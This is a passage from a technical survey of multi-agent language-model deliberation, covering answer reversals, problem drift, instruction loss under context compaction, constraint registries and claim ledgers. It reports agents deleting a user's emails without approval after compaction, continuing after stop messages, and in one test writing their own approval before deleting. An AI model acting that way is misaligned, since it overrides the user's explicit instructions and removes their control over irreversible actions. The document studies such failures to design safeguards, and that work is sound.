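Readers often can't tell from the record which case applies, because a model can write a plausible reason in any of them. Even its private reasoning may not match what it says publicly. In one of Prasad and Nguyen's experiments, the debaters could see each other's confidence ratings. When a model's private reasoning contained a number for its confidence, its public rating differed from that number about 20% of the time.

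Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated the first three causes experimentally. Five GPT-4o agents independently answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent then answered again under three separate conditions, always starting from its first answer. It either reconsidered alone, saw the other agents' answers, or saw their answers and reasoning. This produced 5,200 cases:

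| What the agent did | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Kept its answer alone, but adopted another agent's after seeing only the answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Kept its answer in both of those conditions, but adopted another agent's after seeing the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Changed in some other way | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

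The second row is closest to conformity and the third to persuasion. In the 3,277 cases where an agent kept its answer when alone, it switched to another agent's answer 29.3% of the time after seeing only the answers. Of the cases where an agent changed its answer under at least one condition, 55% included a change when it was alone, so an auditor who attributed every reversal to the discussion would often be wrong.

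The 37% reflects more than random variation, because a request to reconsider can itself suggest that something is wrong. In a test on graduate-level science questions, the agents changed 8.8% of their answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. The rate also depends heavily on the model, so each model needs its own baseline. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when reconsidering alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%.

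A reversal with a stated reason isn't necessarily an improvement, so the auditor has to check whether the reason is sound. When agents changed their answers only after seeing the reasoning, 146 answers went from wrong to right and 166 from right to wrong. In another test, Hao and colleagues selected cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and showed it a wrong answer from another agent. It adopted the answer 64% of the time when no explanation was given, and 87% when the answer came with a plausible but false one.

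An agent that is alone in being right often fails to change the others' answers. Hao and colleagues took 250 cases where an agent had started with a wrong answer and controlled which answers it saw from four others. When one of the four was right, the agent ended up with the right answer 14% of the time. This rose to 61% when two were right and 89% when three were. The agent saw the others' answers without their reasons, so a well-argued minority view might do better.

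Forbidding reversals altogether would be a mistake. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026), three copies of the same model debated multiple-choice questions for three rounds. In 253 of 6,925 debates, a majority that was right at first ended up wrong. Keeping the initial majority answer would have prevented 251 of these errors, but also 804 corrections. The number of reversals alone is also a poor measure of whether a discussion is going well. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers about equally often, yet initially correct Llama majorities were about four times as likely to end up wrong.

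None of this measures how often an agent reverses itself because its earlier statement is gone. Hao and colleagues tested only one round of interaction, and three rounds on a multiple-choice question are far too short to require compaction. The results do show that reversals are common without it. To test for this cause in a real discussion, one can rerun the turn in which the reversal happened:

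| Input for the rerun | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|
| The agent's earlier statement, without anything from the others | How often the agent changes by itself |
| The same, with the others' positions | Conformity, if it changes more often |
| The same, with their positions and reasons | Persuasion, if it changes more often still |
| The original input, with the earlier statement restored if it was missing | Loss of the earlier statement, if it changes less often than with the original input |

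Each version of the input, including the original, needs many runs. If the engineer opposes the closure in 14 of 20 runs with the original input, but in only 5 of 20 when the statement from round 5 is restored, the statement's absence probably contributed to the opposition. If the statement was already in the original input, the model may have overlooked it.

### Problem drift

A group can also move away from its task without any single agent contradicting itself. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, call this problem drift. They measure it by scoring the group's solution after every turn. If $M$ is the score of solution $\hat y$ compared with the reference answer $y$, the change in turn $r$ is

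$$\text{FOCUS}_r=M(\hat y^{(r)},y)-M(\hat y^{(r-1)},y).$$

The changes add up to the last score minus the starting score, and a negative total means that the discussion drifted. For example, if a translation's score falls from 0.90 to 0.86, the total is −0.04.

Three agents, all running on Llama-3.1-70B in the main experiment, discussed each problem for seven turns. The table shows how many discussions ended with a worse or better solution than their first one.

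| Task | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 69.9% | 13.2% |
| Paraphrasing | 69.5% | 26.5% |
| News summaries | 54.1% | 37.9% |
| Following instructions | 11.8% | 6.1% |
| Questions from many subjects | 8.7% | 4.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.7% | 8.1% |
| Commonsense sentence completion | 8.6% | 6.8% |
| Moral judgments | 8.2% | 5.7% |
| Multi-step yes-or-no questions | 5.8% | 3.7% |
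| Algebra problems | 4.7% | 3.8% |

On all ten tasks, more discussions got worse than better. The high figures for writing tasks include small losses, such as when agents kept rewording a good translation. On multiple-choice questions, drift was rarer but more serious, because the group went from a right answer to a wrong one. In 99% of cases, the agents first agreed within two turns, so most of the discussion took place after they had agreed on a solution.

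Eight human experts then reviewed 170 discussions that had drifted. The most common problems were a lack of progress (35%), low-quality feedback (26%) and a lack of clarity (25%).

Context loss may have contributed to these problems. In the main experiment, agents could see only one previous turn and the solution the group had last voted for. An agent that can't see what the others tried three turns ago may well suggest it again, which an expert would probably classify as a lack of progress. But Becker and colleagues didn't compare these agents with others that could read the whole discussion, so the review can't show how much of the drift came from missing context.

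### Keeping to principles in long debates

*Decoupling Thought from Speech* (Masłowski and Chudziak, 2026) tests whether agents stick to assigned principles under pressure. Its crisis simulation, DRAU (Dynamic Resource Allocation under Uncertainty), gives three agents incompatible priorities: one is assigned to save as many essential parts of a system as possible, one to reject sacrificing some parts to save others, and one to put order first. During the debate, the software introduces shocks such as missing information or a new conflict over resources.

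Agents held 270 debates, 90 under each of three conditions. In the first, they spoke without planning. In the second, they planned privately before each turn. In the third, the private planner could also look up the agent's principles, and the speaker received only the finished plan.

| Condition | Argument quality | Adherence to principles | Runs with a severe drop in quality after a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
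| No planning | 0.69 | 0.35 | 75 of 90 |
| Planning | 0.69 | 0.33 | 72 of 90 |
| Planning with principles | 0.82 | 0.38 | 4 of 90 |

Planning with principles clearly raised the quality score, but agents' adherence to their roles barely changed on average, and in one of the three scenarios it was slightly lower than without planning. An agent can therefore argue better without following its role much more closely. A judge model assigned the quality scores, and its ratings of separate test arguments correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.38).

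The DRAU study doesn't isolate context loss either. Masłowski and Chudziak varied planning and access to the principles, not how much of the earlier debate the agents could read. The adherence scores are also averaged over whole debates, so they can't show whether agents gradually abandoned their principles or followed them loosely from the start. A study measuring the effect of context loss would have to keep planning and access to the principles the same, change only how many old turns the agents see, and score adherence after every round.

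## Keeping user instructions outside the summary

An instruction can disappear from a long session, just as an argument can. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment research at Meta, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". OpenClaw started deleting emails anyway. Yue sent several messages telling it to stop, then rushed to the computer it was running on. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explains that the same request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction to wait.

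Compaction may not be the whole explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but may have missed one. The loss of the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop.

### The inbox experiment

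Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The mailbox held 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens. The agent could list, read, send and delete emails, and deletions needed no confirmation. The user asked for suggestions and added "don't act until I tell you to". When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software replaced it with a summary. A scripted user then told the agent to continue, but never approved a deletion.

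| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorized deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction restated | 13 of 100 |

Wang and colleagues made only 20 separate runs up to the point of compaction, then continued each with five different phrases, such as "Keep going." Zero deletions in 20 runs is compatible with a true deletion rate of up to about 14%, so the first row is weaker evidence than it looks.

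The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%).

For the last row, the scripted user repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, with the same summary and mailbox as before. In one of the 13 failures, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

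The experiment compares an early stage of the task with a later one, so something other than compaction could have contributed. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) avoided this problem by giving agents the same request with and without compaction. Seven models each worked on nine tasks with a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company. They never broke the rule when they had the full history, but broke it in 30% of cases after compaction. When the software re-inserted the rule after the summary, violations fell to zero. This didn't make agents overcautious either, since three of the models still completed 99% of the permitted actions in a separate test.

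Restating the rule probably worked better for Chen partly because those agents had to make only one tool call after reading it. The inbox agent went on reading emails, so the restated instruction was soon far back in its context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that a prohibition can lose its effect this way even without compaction. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, although it always included a required incident number. Many of the models tested are old, and one, Gemma 4 31B, almost never broke a rule. Still, restating an instruction once may not be enough for a long session.

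### How CONPACT measures loss

Wang and colleagues call an instruction like Yue's a side constraint. It governs how a model carries out a task, and it stays in force until the user changes or revokes it or it no longer applies. They wrote 15 side constraints, three for each of five types:

| Type | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do | Draft emails, but don't send them |
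| Information | What the agent may read or pass on | Never include my name |
| Process | How the agent reaches an answer | Always search the web first |
| Preference | Which of several valid options it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of the reply | Use bullet points only |

Their test suite, CONPACT, contains 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens for each of three scenarios. Each chat history joins about 128 conversations between people and ChatGPT, each tool-use history joins about seven agent sessions, and each research history is a single session that starts from one question. In the standard test, the researchers insert one constraint into the first user message and then compact the history. Testing 15 constraints in 50 histories gives 750 cases per scenario for each way of compacting.

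The two measures are retention and compliance. Retention is the share of cases in which the compacted text still states the constraint. GPT-5.4 judged retention and agreed with a human annotator on all 50 cases that both checked. Compliance is the share of cases in which a model that reads the compacted text chooses the permitted response to a new request. The model chooses between two responses, so guessing gives 50%.

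To correct for guessing, Wang and colleagues also calculate effective retention:

$$\text{ER}=\frac{c_{\text{compacted}}-c_{\text{none}}}{c_{\text{appended}}-c_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{compacted}}$ is compliance after ordinary compaction, $c_{\text{none}}$ is compliance when the full history never contained the constraint, and $c_{\text{appended}}$ is compliance when the constraint comes right after the compacted text. A score of 0 means the model behaves as if it never received the instruction, and a score of 1 means it behaves as if it had just received it.

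### How many constraints survived

On average, 17% of the constraints survived compaction, but the results varied widely:

| Summarizer and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
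| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The average also includes two methods that don't write summaries and retained almost nothing. One keeps the last five turns, and the other deletes single words with LLMLingua-2. Without these methods, the open-weight summarizers averaged 9% and GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50%, even though its histories were more than twice as long (220,000 tokens).

GPT-5.4-mini's results ranged from 6.7% to 98.0%, depending on the prompt and the material. The Pi prompt has a section for constraints and preferences, while the Anthropic prompt is a more general request for the current state, next steps and lessons learned. The dedicated section helped greatly in the research sessions, but GPT-5.4-mini did worse with the Pi prompt in the chats. A summarizing prompt that works for one kind of session therefore needs retesting before it is used for another.

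These percentages are probably too pessimistic for a deliberation with longer summaries. The compacted text was on average 182 times shorter than the history, whereas the bridge summary is 18 times shorter than its source. Chen found that 23% of the summaries kept the rule when the limit was 15 words, compared with 88% when it was 300 words.

The inserted constraints have little to do with the surrounding text, which might make them easier to drop. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues (requests for changes to software), using the histories of coding agents working on those issues. Retention was 28.6% at best. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, because the agents sometimes repeated a constraint while they worked.

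Summaries of real coding sessions can preserve much more. Salle and colleagues examined 44 sessions in which people worked with Claude Code, and found that the next summary kept 81% of 269 user constraints. Summaries dropped only 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. An agent can check its own files to recover much of what it is supposed to build, but instructions about its conduct may exist only in the conversation, as may an objection that nobody has answered.

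### Length, position, wording and repetition

Summaries kept more constraints when the history was short. In the tool-use sessions, retention reached about 90% with histories of 10,000 tokens. It also depended on where the constraint was. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt:

| Position of the constraint | 50,000-token history | 100,000-token history |
|---|---|---|
| First user message | 59% | 36% |
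| Middle user message | 70% | 57% |
| Last user message | 81% | 80% |

A constraint's distance from the end of the history, where the request to summarize comes, seems to explain most of this. The summaries kept constraints at the start of the shorter history about as often as those in the middle of the longer one (59% and 57%), and both were about 50,000 tokens from the end. Summary length may also matter, since here too the summaries were hardly longer when the history was longer.

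At the first compaction of the bridge discussion, the ambulance claim from round 1 is the farthest back, which is the least favorable position. Compacting earlier would shorten that distance but produce more summaries of summaries. Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions, so they can't say which effect is larger. In the coding tasks of Salle and colleagues, about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction, an average of 1.93 by the tenth, and 2.65 by the thirtieth.

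Emphatic wording helped somewhat. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 24% of plainly worded constraints in the tool-use sessions. Adding "This is an important constraint:" raised this to 38%, and adding "For the rest of this session" raised it to 36%. Using both gave 37%, about the same as either alone. In the chats, repeating a constraint in up to about ten different turns improved retention considerably, but repeating it in more than 30 added little.

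Telling the summarizer to preserve every lasting constraint also helped, but not enough. In the chats, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### A registry of constraints

Wang and colleagues then took the job away from the summarizer. They had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, collect the constraints in a separate list, the registry:

1. After each user message, the software sends the small model that message, the assistant's previous reply and the current registry. The previous reply is there only to clarify phrases such as "do that going forward".
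2. The small model looks for instructions that are meant to last. The prompt tells it to ask whether an instruction would still apply if the user raised an unrelated question several turns later, and to leave out uncertain cases.
3. For each constraint it finds, it writes a one-sentence version and quotes the words that support it. It skips constraints that are already in the registry, even if the user has phrased them differently.
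4. The software adds the new constraints to the registry.
5. At compaction, an ordinary summarizer condenses the history, and the software puts the registry after the summary.

If $C(H^t)$ is the summary of the history up to turn $t$ and $S^t$ is the registry, the new context is

$$\hat H^t = C(H^t)\oplus S^t,$$

where $\oplus$ means that one text follows the other. Neither the summarizer nor the main model needs any training, and later compactions can't shorten the registry.

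| Scenario | Retention, compacted text | Retention, registry | Compliance, compacted text | Compliance, registry added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

The figures for the compacted text are averages that include the two methods that use no summarizer. With only the four open-weight summarizers, retention would be about 17%, 8% and 2%, so the registry would still have a large advantage.

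It probably helps that the small model has only one job and reads one message at a time instead of 100,000 tokens at once. Reading one message at a time seems especially important, since a summarizer explicitly told to keep constraints still lost most of them in the chats.

The registry missed action constraints most often, about 12% of them on average and 17% in the chats. These include instructions to ask for approval before sending a message or running a command, so a single omission can lead to an action the user didn't approve. The high retention rate also doesn't measure how many unnecessary entries the registry contains.

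Running the small model adds little delay. It took 0.03 seconds for a research history with a single user message and at most 12.93 seconds for a chat history. Chat histories averaged 257 user messages, so this is about 0.05 seconds per message. Simple pattern matching is an alternative that needs less computation. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), re-inserting rules detected by a text pattern raised the share preserved by LLMLingua-2 from 2–55% to 60–83%.

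### Why showing the instruction again helps

After ordinary compaction, the model complied with the instruction about 54% of the time, only slightly more than the 46% to 51% for models that never received it. Even when the model could read the original instruction in an uncompacted history, it complied in only 65% of the tool-use cases, 71% of the research cases and 59% of the chat cases. This is an effective retention of 19% to 46%, compared with at least 95% for the registry.

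Most of the registry's benefit therefore comes from showing the instruction separately, right before the request, which makes the model less likely to overlook it. In the tool-use sessions, the registry raised compliance by 42 percentage points. Having the full history, where no instruction is lost, would have raised it by only 11.

The result also held for six of the constraints when Wang and colleagues let the model write freely and call tools instead of answering multiple-choice questions. The model complied 32% of the time with only the summary, 73% with the full history and almost 100% when the constraint came right after the summary.

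*RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) reports a similar effect in an assistant with a searchable memory. In 20 test scenarios, the user had mentioned a rule in passing, for example that every public part of a web service needs a limit on requests. The memory system found the passage with the rule every time, but the assistant often didn't apply it. Using an extra model call to list standing rules in a labelled block at the top of the context raised the success rate from 53% to 95%. Using that call to write a general summary instead lowered the rate to 40%. The block was at the top here and at the end in CONPACT, so setting the rules apart from other text may matter more than their position.

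However, CONPACT tests the easiest case, because the request immediately follows the registry. In the inbox experiment, the restated instruction was in a similar place when the agent resumed work, but the agent still went on to delete emails in 13% of sessions. An agent that works for many turns between compactions should probably see the registry on every turn. Even then, the registry is no substitute for a delete tool that cannot run without the user's approval.

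### From instructions to arguments

The registry can protect the instructions in a deliberation. If the city says in round 5 that no plan may close the bridge on market days, the registry can record this like any other side constraint. Alternatively, the software could add it to the agents' system prompts, which many systems leave out of compaction. When Chen put rules in the system prompt, compaction caused no violations. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the same rules came from a user message, and by 33 points when they came from a tool's output.

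Arguments also need storage that later summaries can't rewrite, and having a model read each turn soon after it is written should help there too. But the ambulance claim would never get into Wang and colleagues' registry, because the extractor ignores everything the agents write. Its question about unrelated topics also wouldn't help it choose among arguments, and a better one would be whether a claim could change the decision.

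A list of claims would also take up far more space than user instructions do. Each CONPACT case tests a single inserted constraint, and the rules that Chen re-inserted averaged 47 tokens. Agents still followed the relevant rule when Chen put 15 irrelevant ones next to it. By round 23, the five bridge agents have written 115 turns. With two new claims per turn and 30 tokens per claim, the list would have 230 entries and take up 6,900 tokens, more than the 4,000-token summary. At that length, agents might overlook a claim in the list just as they do in the discussion.

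Claims in a discussion overlap more than one user's instructions do. The emergency planner might say that ambulance trips will take longer, and the residents' representative might say that elderly people on the far bank will wait longer for help. A model that removes paraphrases could treat the second claim as a duplicate and lose the information about who is affected.

The two kinds of entry also have different authority. Agents should follow the city's instruction because the city is entitled to give it, but they should question the emergency planner's claim, which might be wrong. If the software lists the six-minute delay among the standing rules, agents may accept it without checking. The label has to show who made the claim and that it is still open to dispute.

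Finally, the software has to be able to update entries. The registry only grows, so an instruction such as "don't act until I tell you to" stays in it even after the user gives permission. Other memory systems have similar problems. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) reports tests in which Graphiti, a system that stores facts with the dates on which they were valid, returned revoked rules by default, while other systems withheld or removed them. For instructions, it is usually enough to record whether they are still in force. For claims, the software also has to store the replies, because a claim can receive a partial answer, a poor answer or a good answer that somebody later refutes.

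## Recording claims and replies in a ledger

Like the constraint registry, a ledger of claims and replies is stored outside the summary, so compaction can't shorten it. The software updates the ledger after every round, while the original turns are still in view.

### What an entry contains

Each entry holds one claim. The entry for the emergency planner's ambulance claim might look like this:

| Field | Content |
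|---|---|
| Identifier | A |
| Exact wording | "According to the ambulance service, closing the bridge would probably add six minutes to each trip to the far bank." |
| Speaker | Emergency planner |
| Round | 1 |
| Supporting evidence | Estimate from the ambulance service, no document yet |
| Conditions or caveats | "Probably"; assumes a full closure |
| Replies | None |
| Status | Unanswered |
| Pointer to the original | Round 1, turn 4, sentence 2 |

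With an identifier, an agent can write "in reply to A", which is easier to process than a paraphrase of the claim. The caveat field repeats the word "probably" because labelled caveats survive later shortening better than caveats in running text. The pointer lets a reader see the claim in context and lets a program check the quotation. If the quoted words don't occur at that place in the record, the model that filled in the entry misquoted or invented them. This check can't find claims that the model left out.

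A reply that makes its own claim gets a separate entry, since someone may dispute that claim too. A reply that simply agrees only changes the status of the claim it accepts.

A full entry takes about 120 tokens, so the 230 entries estimated for round 23 would take about 27,600. The agents don't need every field. Showing them only the identifier, wording, speaker and status cuts the list to roughly the 6,900 tokens estimated earlier, and the software can supply the other fields on request.

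### Updating the ledger after a round

1. Extract the claims. A model reads one new turn at a time, lists the claims that could affect the decision and quotes each of them. The software checks the quotations against the record.
2. Merge duplicates. A model compares each new claim with the existing entries. If the claim adds nothing to one of them, the software adds the new speaker and round to that entry. If it adds a figure, a condition or an affected group, it gets its own entry with a link to the older one.
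3. Link the replies. A model finds the earlier entries to which the turn gives a relevant reply, and quotes that reply. One turn can reply to several entries, and the entries can come from any earlier round.
4. Change the status. A new entry starts as unanswered. It becomes answered or conceded under the same rules as in the audit of a finished record, and withdrawn when its speaker takes it back.
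5. Save the history. The software stores each change together with the turn that caused it, and never deletes an entry.

If all the agents write at once, the software can reject any link between two turns of the same round, because neither agent had read the other's turn. With more than two agents, the ledger also has to record who conceded a claim, because the budget officer can accept the ambulance claim without the traffic planner accepting it.

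If the model merges two different claims, one of them disappears from the ledger, and a reply to the other makes both look answered. Failing to merge two versions of the same claim only makes the ledger slightly longer, so the model should merge only when it is confident that the new claim adds nothing. A false reply link is just as harmful as a wrong merge, because it takes a neglected claim off the list of unanswered ones. A person should check the links for the claims that matter most. If a link is wrong, they can use the saved history to undo it.

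The extra cost is modest. Suppose a model reads each turn once in each of the first three steps, and also reads the list of entries in steps 2 and 3. The list averages about 3,450 tokens over the 23 rounds, so processing all 115 turns takes about 1.07 million input tokens, or about $11 at $10 per million. A smaller model would cost less.

### The bridge ledger

Here are six entries from the bridge discussion, with shortened wording:

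| Entry | Claim | Speaker and round | Replies to | Reply received | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Closing the bridge lengthens ambulance trips | Emergency planner, 1 | – | None | Unanswered |
| B | Inspectors found cracks | Structural engineer, 2 | – | B1 | Answered |
| B1 | The cracks can be repaired under traffic | Budget officer, 3 | B | None | Unanswered |
| C | Traffic can use the ring road | Traffic planner, 3 | – | C1 | Answered |
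| C1 | The ring road is full at rush hour | Residents' representative, 4 | C | C2 | Answered |
| C2 | A new lane opens in May | Traffic planner, 5 | C1 | None | Unanswered |

To find the unanswered entries, let $E$ be the set of entries and let $R$ contain the pair $(y,x)$ whenever $y$ replies to $x$. If nobody has conceded or withdrawn anything, the unanswered entries are

$$U=\{x\in E:\ \text{there is no } y\in E \text{ with } (y,x)\in R\}.$$

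Here $R$ contains $(B1,B)$, $(C1,C)$ and $(C2,C1)$. B, C and C1 each appear as the second member of a pair, so they have replies. A, B1 and C2 have no replies.

Nobody has responded to A. B1 and C2 each came last in an exchange, perhaps because the other agents were satisfied, but both are still worth checking. If the structural engineer knows that the cracks are too deep to repair under traffic, B1 is wrong and B remains a reason to close the bridge. If the closure starts in March, a lane that opens in May won't help for the first two months. A list of topics would show that the agents had discussed the cracks and the ring road, but it wouldn't show either of these problems.

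The number of unanswered entries is a poor measure of progress. If the traffic planner disputes the ambulance claim in round 24, A is answered, but the planner's reply is a new unanswered entry, so there are still three. The number falls only when somebody concedes a claim, withdraws one, or closes an entry for another reason, or when a single reply deals with several entries. Checking whether the same entries stay on the list for many rounds is more informative.

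### Commitment stores

The method goes back to the philosopher Charles Hamblin's 1970 book *Fallacies*. Hamblin wanted to explain errors such as begging the question, where an argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. Such an argument can be formally valid, so formal logic alone can't explain what is wrong with it. Hamblin instead treated a discussion as a game with rules, in which some fallacies are illegal moves. According to McMaster University's notes on the book, some of the rules govern commitment stores, which keep track of the commitments each speaker makes at each turn. One of the games Hamblin described was a medieval debating exercise called Obligation.

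*Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) reviews the systems that followed. A commitment is a position that somebody has publicly taken, whether or not they believe it. A defendant who maintains their innocence is committed to that claim even if they know the charge is true. Separating commitment from belief is convenient when the agents are language models, because the software can record what an agent wrote without working out what the model believes.

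A commitment store alone doesn't show which claims are unanswered. In the bridge discussion, A would be only in the emergency planner's store and B only in the structural engineer's, and nothing in the stores would show that B has had a reply and A hasn't. So the ledger also needs links between entries. In the systems that Prakken reviews, the typical replies to a claim are a request for reasons, an opposing claim and a concession. Concessions and retractions have no typical reply, which fits the rule that they don't become unanswered entries.

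Some claims can go unanswered without harm. In Prakken's example, Paul claims that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga objects that newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause, and Paul replies that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Olga then points out that the car has a very high top speed, and Paul gives up his claim that it is safe. Olga never answers his point about newspapers, but it no longer matters. A ledger would still list it as unanswered until somebody closed it.

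Formal systems can also treat silence as agreement. In Mackenzie's 1979 system, which Prakken discusses, a claim commits the listener as well as the speaker until the listener challenges it. Under this rule, all the bridge agents would have been committed to the ambulance claim from round 1, and a claim everybody overlooked would be recorded as common ground.

### Commitment stores for language models

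Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, turned Prakken's framework into working software called PERSUASIO. They used it to run 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 students and nine setups built on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. A model classifies each sentence of a turn as one of six moves, with the two previous turns as context. Four of the moves change the speaker's commitment store:

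| Move | Effect on the speaker's store | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Adds the claim, unless it is already there | "The bridge should stay open." |
| Since | Adds the supporting reasons, unless they are already there | "Because the cracks can be repaired under traffic." |
| Concede | Adds the other side's claim | "I accept that the ring road is full at rush hour." |
| Retract | Removes the claim | "I no longer maintain that the ring road has room." |

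The other two moves are asking for reasons and asking for an opinion, and neither changes the store. A sentence that gives reasons counts as a "since" move if it follows a challenge, and as a claim otherwise. A debate ends when a speaker concedes the opponent's opening claim or retracts their own.

Before adding a claim or reason, PERSUASIO prompts a model to check whether the new statement is "already in or semantically similar to the user's set of commitments". If the model returns true, the software discards the statement. This catches paraphrases that a search for identical words would miss, but it can also discard a statement that is similar to an earlier one but differs in meaning. For example, if the traffic planner has already claimed that the ring road has room at noon, the model might classify the claim that it has room at rush hour as similar, and the second claim would be lost.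 Robinson and colleagues also describe the check as testing whether the existing commitments entail the new statement, which is a stricter and safer condition. They don't report how often the check is right.

Robinson and colleagues did test the classification of moves, on 60 sentences they had labelled by hand. The three models scored between 0.60 and 0.62 on F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds (1 is perfect). Much of the error came from confusing the two kinds of question, which hardly matters for a ledger because a question doesn't answer a claim. But when the researchers left out both kinds of question, GPT-4o still scored only about 0.75 on the four moves that matter. Current models are probably better, and a few dozen hand-labelled sentences from a real deliberation would be enough to check this roughly.

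The debates don't show whether commitment stores help. Crowdworkers who compared excerpts found all nine model setups more persuasive than any student, while a student came first in the ranking based on who conceded or retracted. Both results compare debaters with one another, and there was no version of the debates without the stores. The models also had the full history in their prompts, so they didn't need the stores to remember what had been said.

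A deliberation shouldn't copy two features of PERSUASIO's design. First, PERSUASIO removes retracted claims from its store. A ledger should keep them with the status "withdrawn", so that a reader can see what changed and why. Second, each model judges for itself whether it has conceded or retracted its main claim. Robinson and colleagues note that some models may be more willing to concede than others, which would distort the results. A separate model should update the ledger, preferably one with no role in the discussion.

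### TreeDebater's debate flow tree

Competitive debaters take notes on which arguments the other side has attacked and which still stand. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes TreeDebater, a system that keeps similar notes in two debate flow trees, one for its own side and one for the opponent's. Each node contains a claim, the arguments for it, its state (proposed or attacked) and the number of times debaters have returned to it.

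After each speech, TreeDebater updates the trees as follows:

- For a new claim, it creates a node below the root and marks it as proposed.
- For any other move, it looks for the node whose claim is most similar in meaning to the target of the move, with a minimum similarity of 0.8, and adds one to that node's visit count.
- If the move reinforces the claim, TreeDebater adds the new argument to the node.
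- If the move attacks the claim, TreeDebater marks the node as attacked and creates a node for the attack below it, marked as proposed.

These rules give the same result as the ledger when applied to the bridge discussion. A starts as proposed and stays that way. B becomes attacked when B1 arrives, C when C1 arrives, and C1 when C2 arrives. The nodes still marked as proposed are A, B1 and C2.

TreeDebater chooses its next move from a list of available actions, which include rebutting attacks at the ends of the branches, attacking other claims, reinforcing its own and proposing new ones. It uses visit counts to estimate how important each point is. This estimate may work in a contest, where both sides keep returning to the main issues, but in a deliberation it would rank the ambulance claim last, because no agent has returned to it.

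For each action, TreeDebater then looks up arguments that it prepared before the debate. It stores these in a second kind of tree, the rehearsal tree, which contains likely counterarguments, replies to those and so on. The strength of an argument $x$, looking $k$ steps ahead, is

$$f_k(x)=f_0(x)-\gamma\max_{y\in\text{Child}(x)}f_{k-1}(y),$$

where $f_0$ is a score for the argument alone, $\text{Child}(x)$ is the set of prepared counterarguments and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later replies. The formula assumes that the opponent picks the strongest counterargument.

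Suppose C, C1 and C2 score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 on their own, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. Looking one step ahead, C is worth 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. Looking two steps ahead, C1 is worth 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35, because C2 weakens it, and C rises to 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.625. TreeDebater looks ahead one step for each remaining speech in which someone could reply. A language model then uses this information to choose actions and write the speech.

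The scores are rough. They come from two small models trained on people's ratings of arguments from the debate website Kialo. The models predicted the correct impact level, out of three, for 67% of supporting arguments and 72% of attacking ones.

Wang and colleagues compared TreeDebater with Agent4Debate, an earlier system with several cooperating agents, using the same underlying models for both. In one test, participants heard the first part of a debate, then compared two versions of the next speech. In the other, they heard full debates and voted before and after.

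| Measure | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Single speeches: TreeDebater better | 45% | 50% |
| Single speeches: tie | 27% | 30% |
| Single speeches: Agent4Debate better | 28% | 20% |
| Full debates: votes that moved toward TreeDebater | 46% | 40% |
| Full debates: votes that moved toward Agent4Debate | 13% | 30% |

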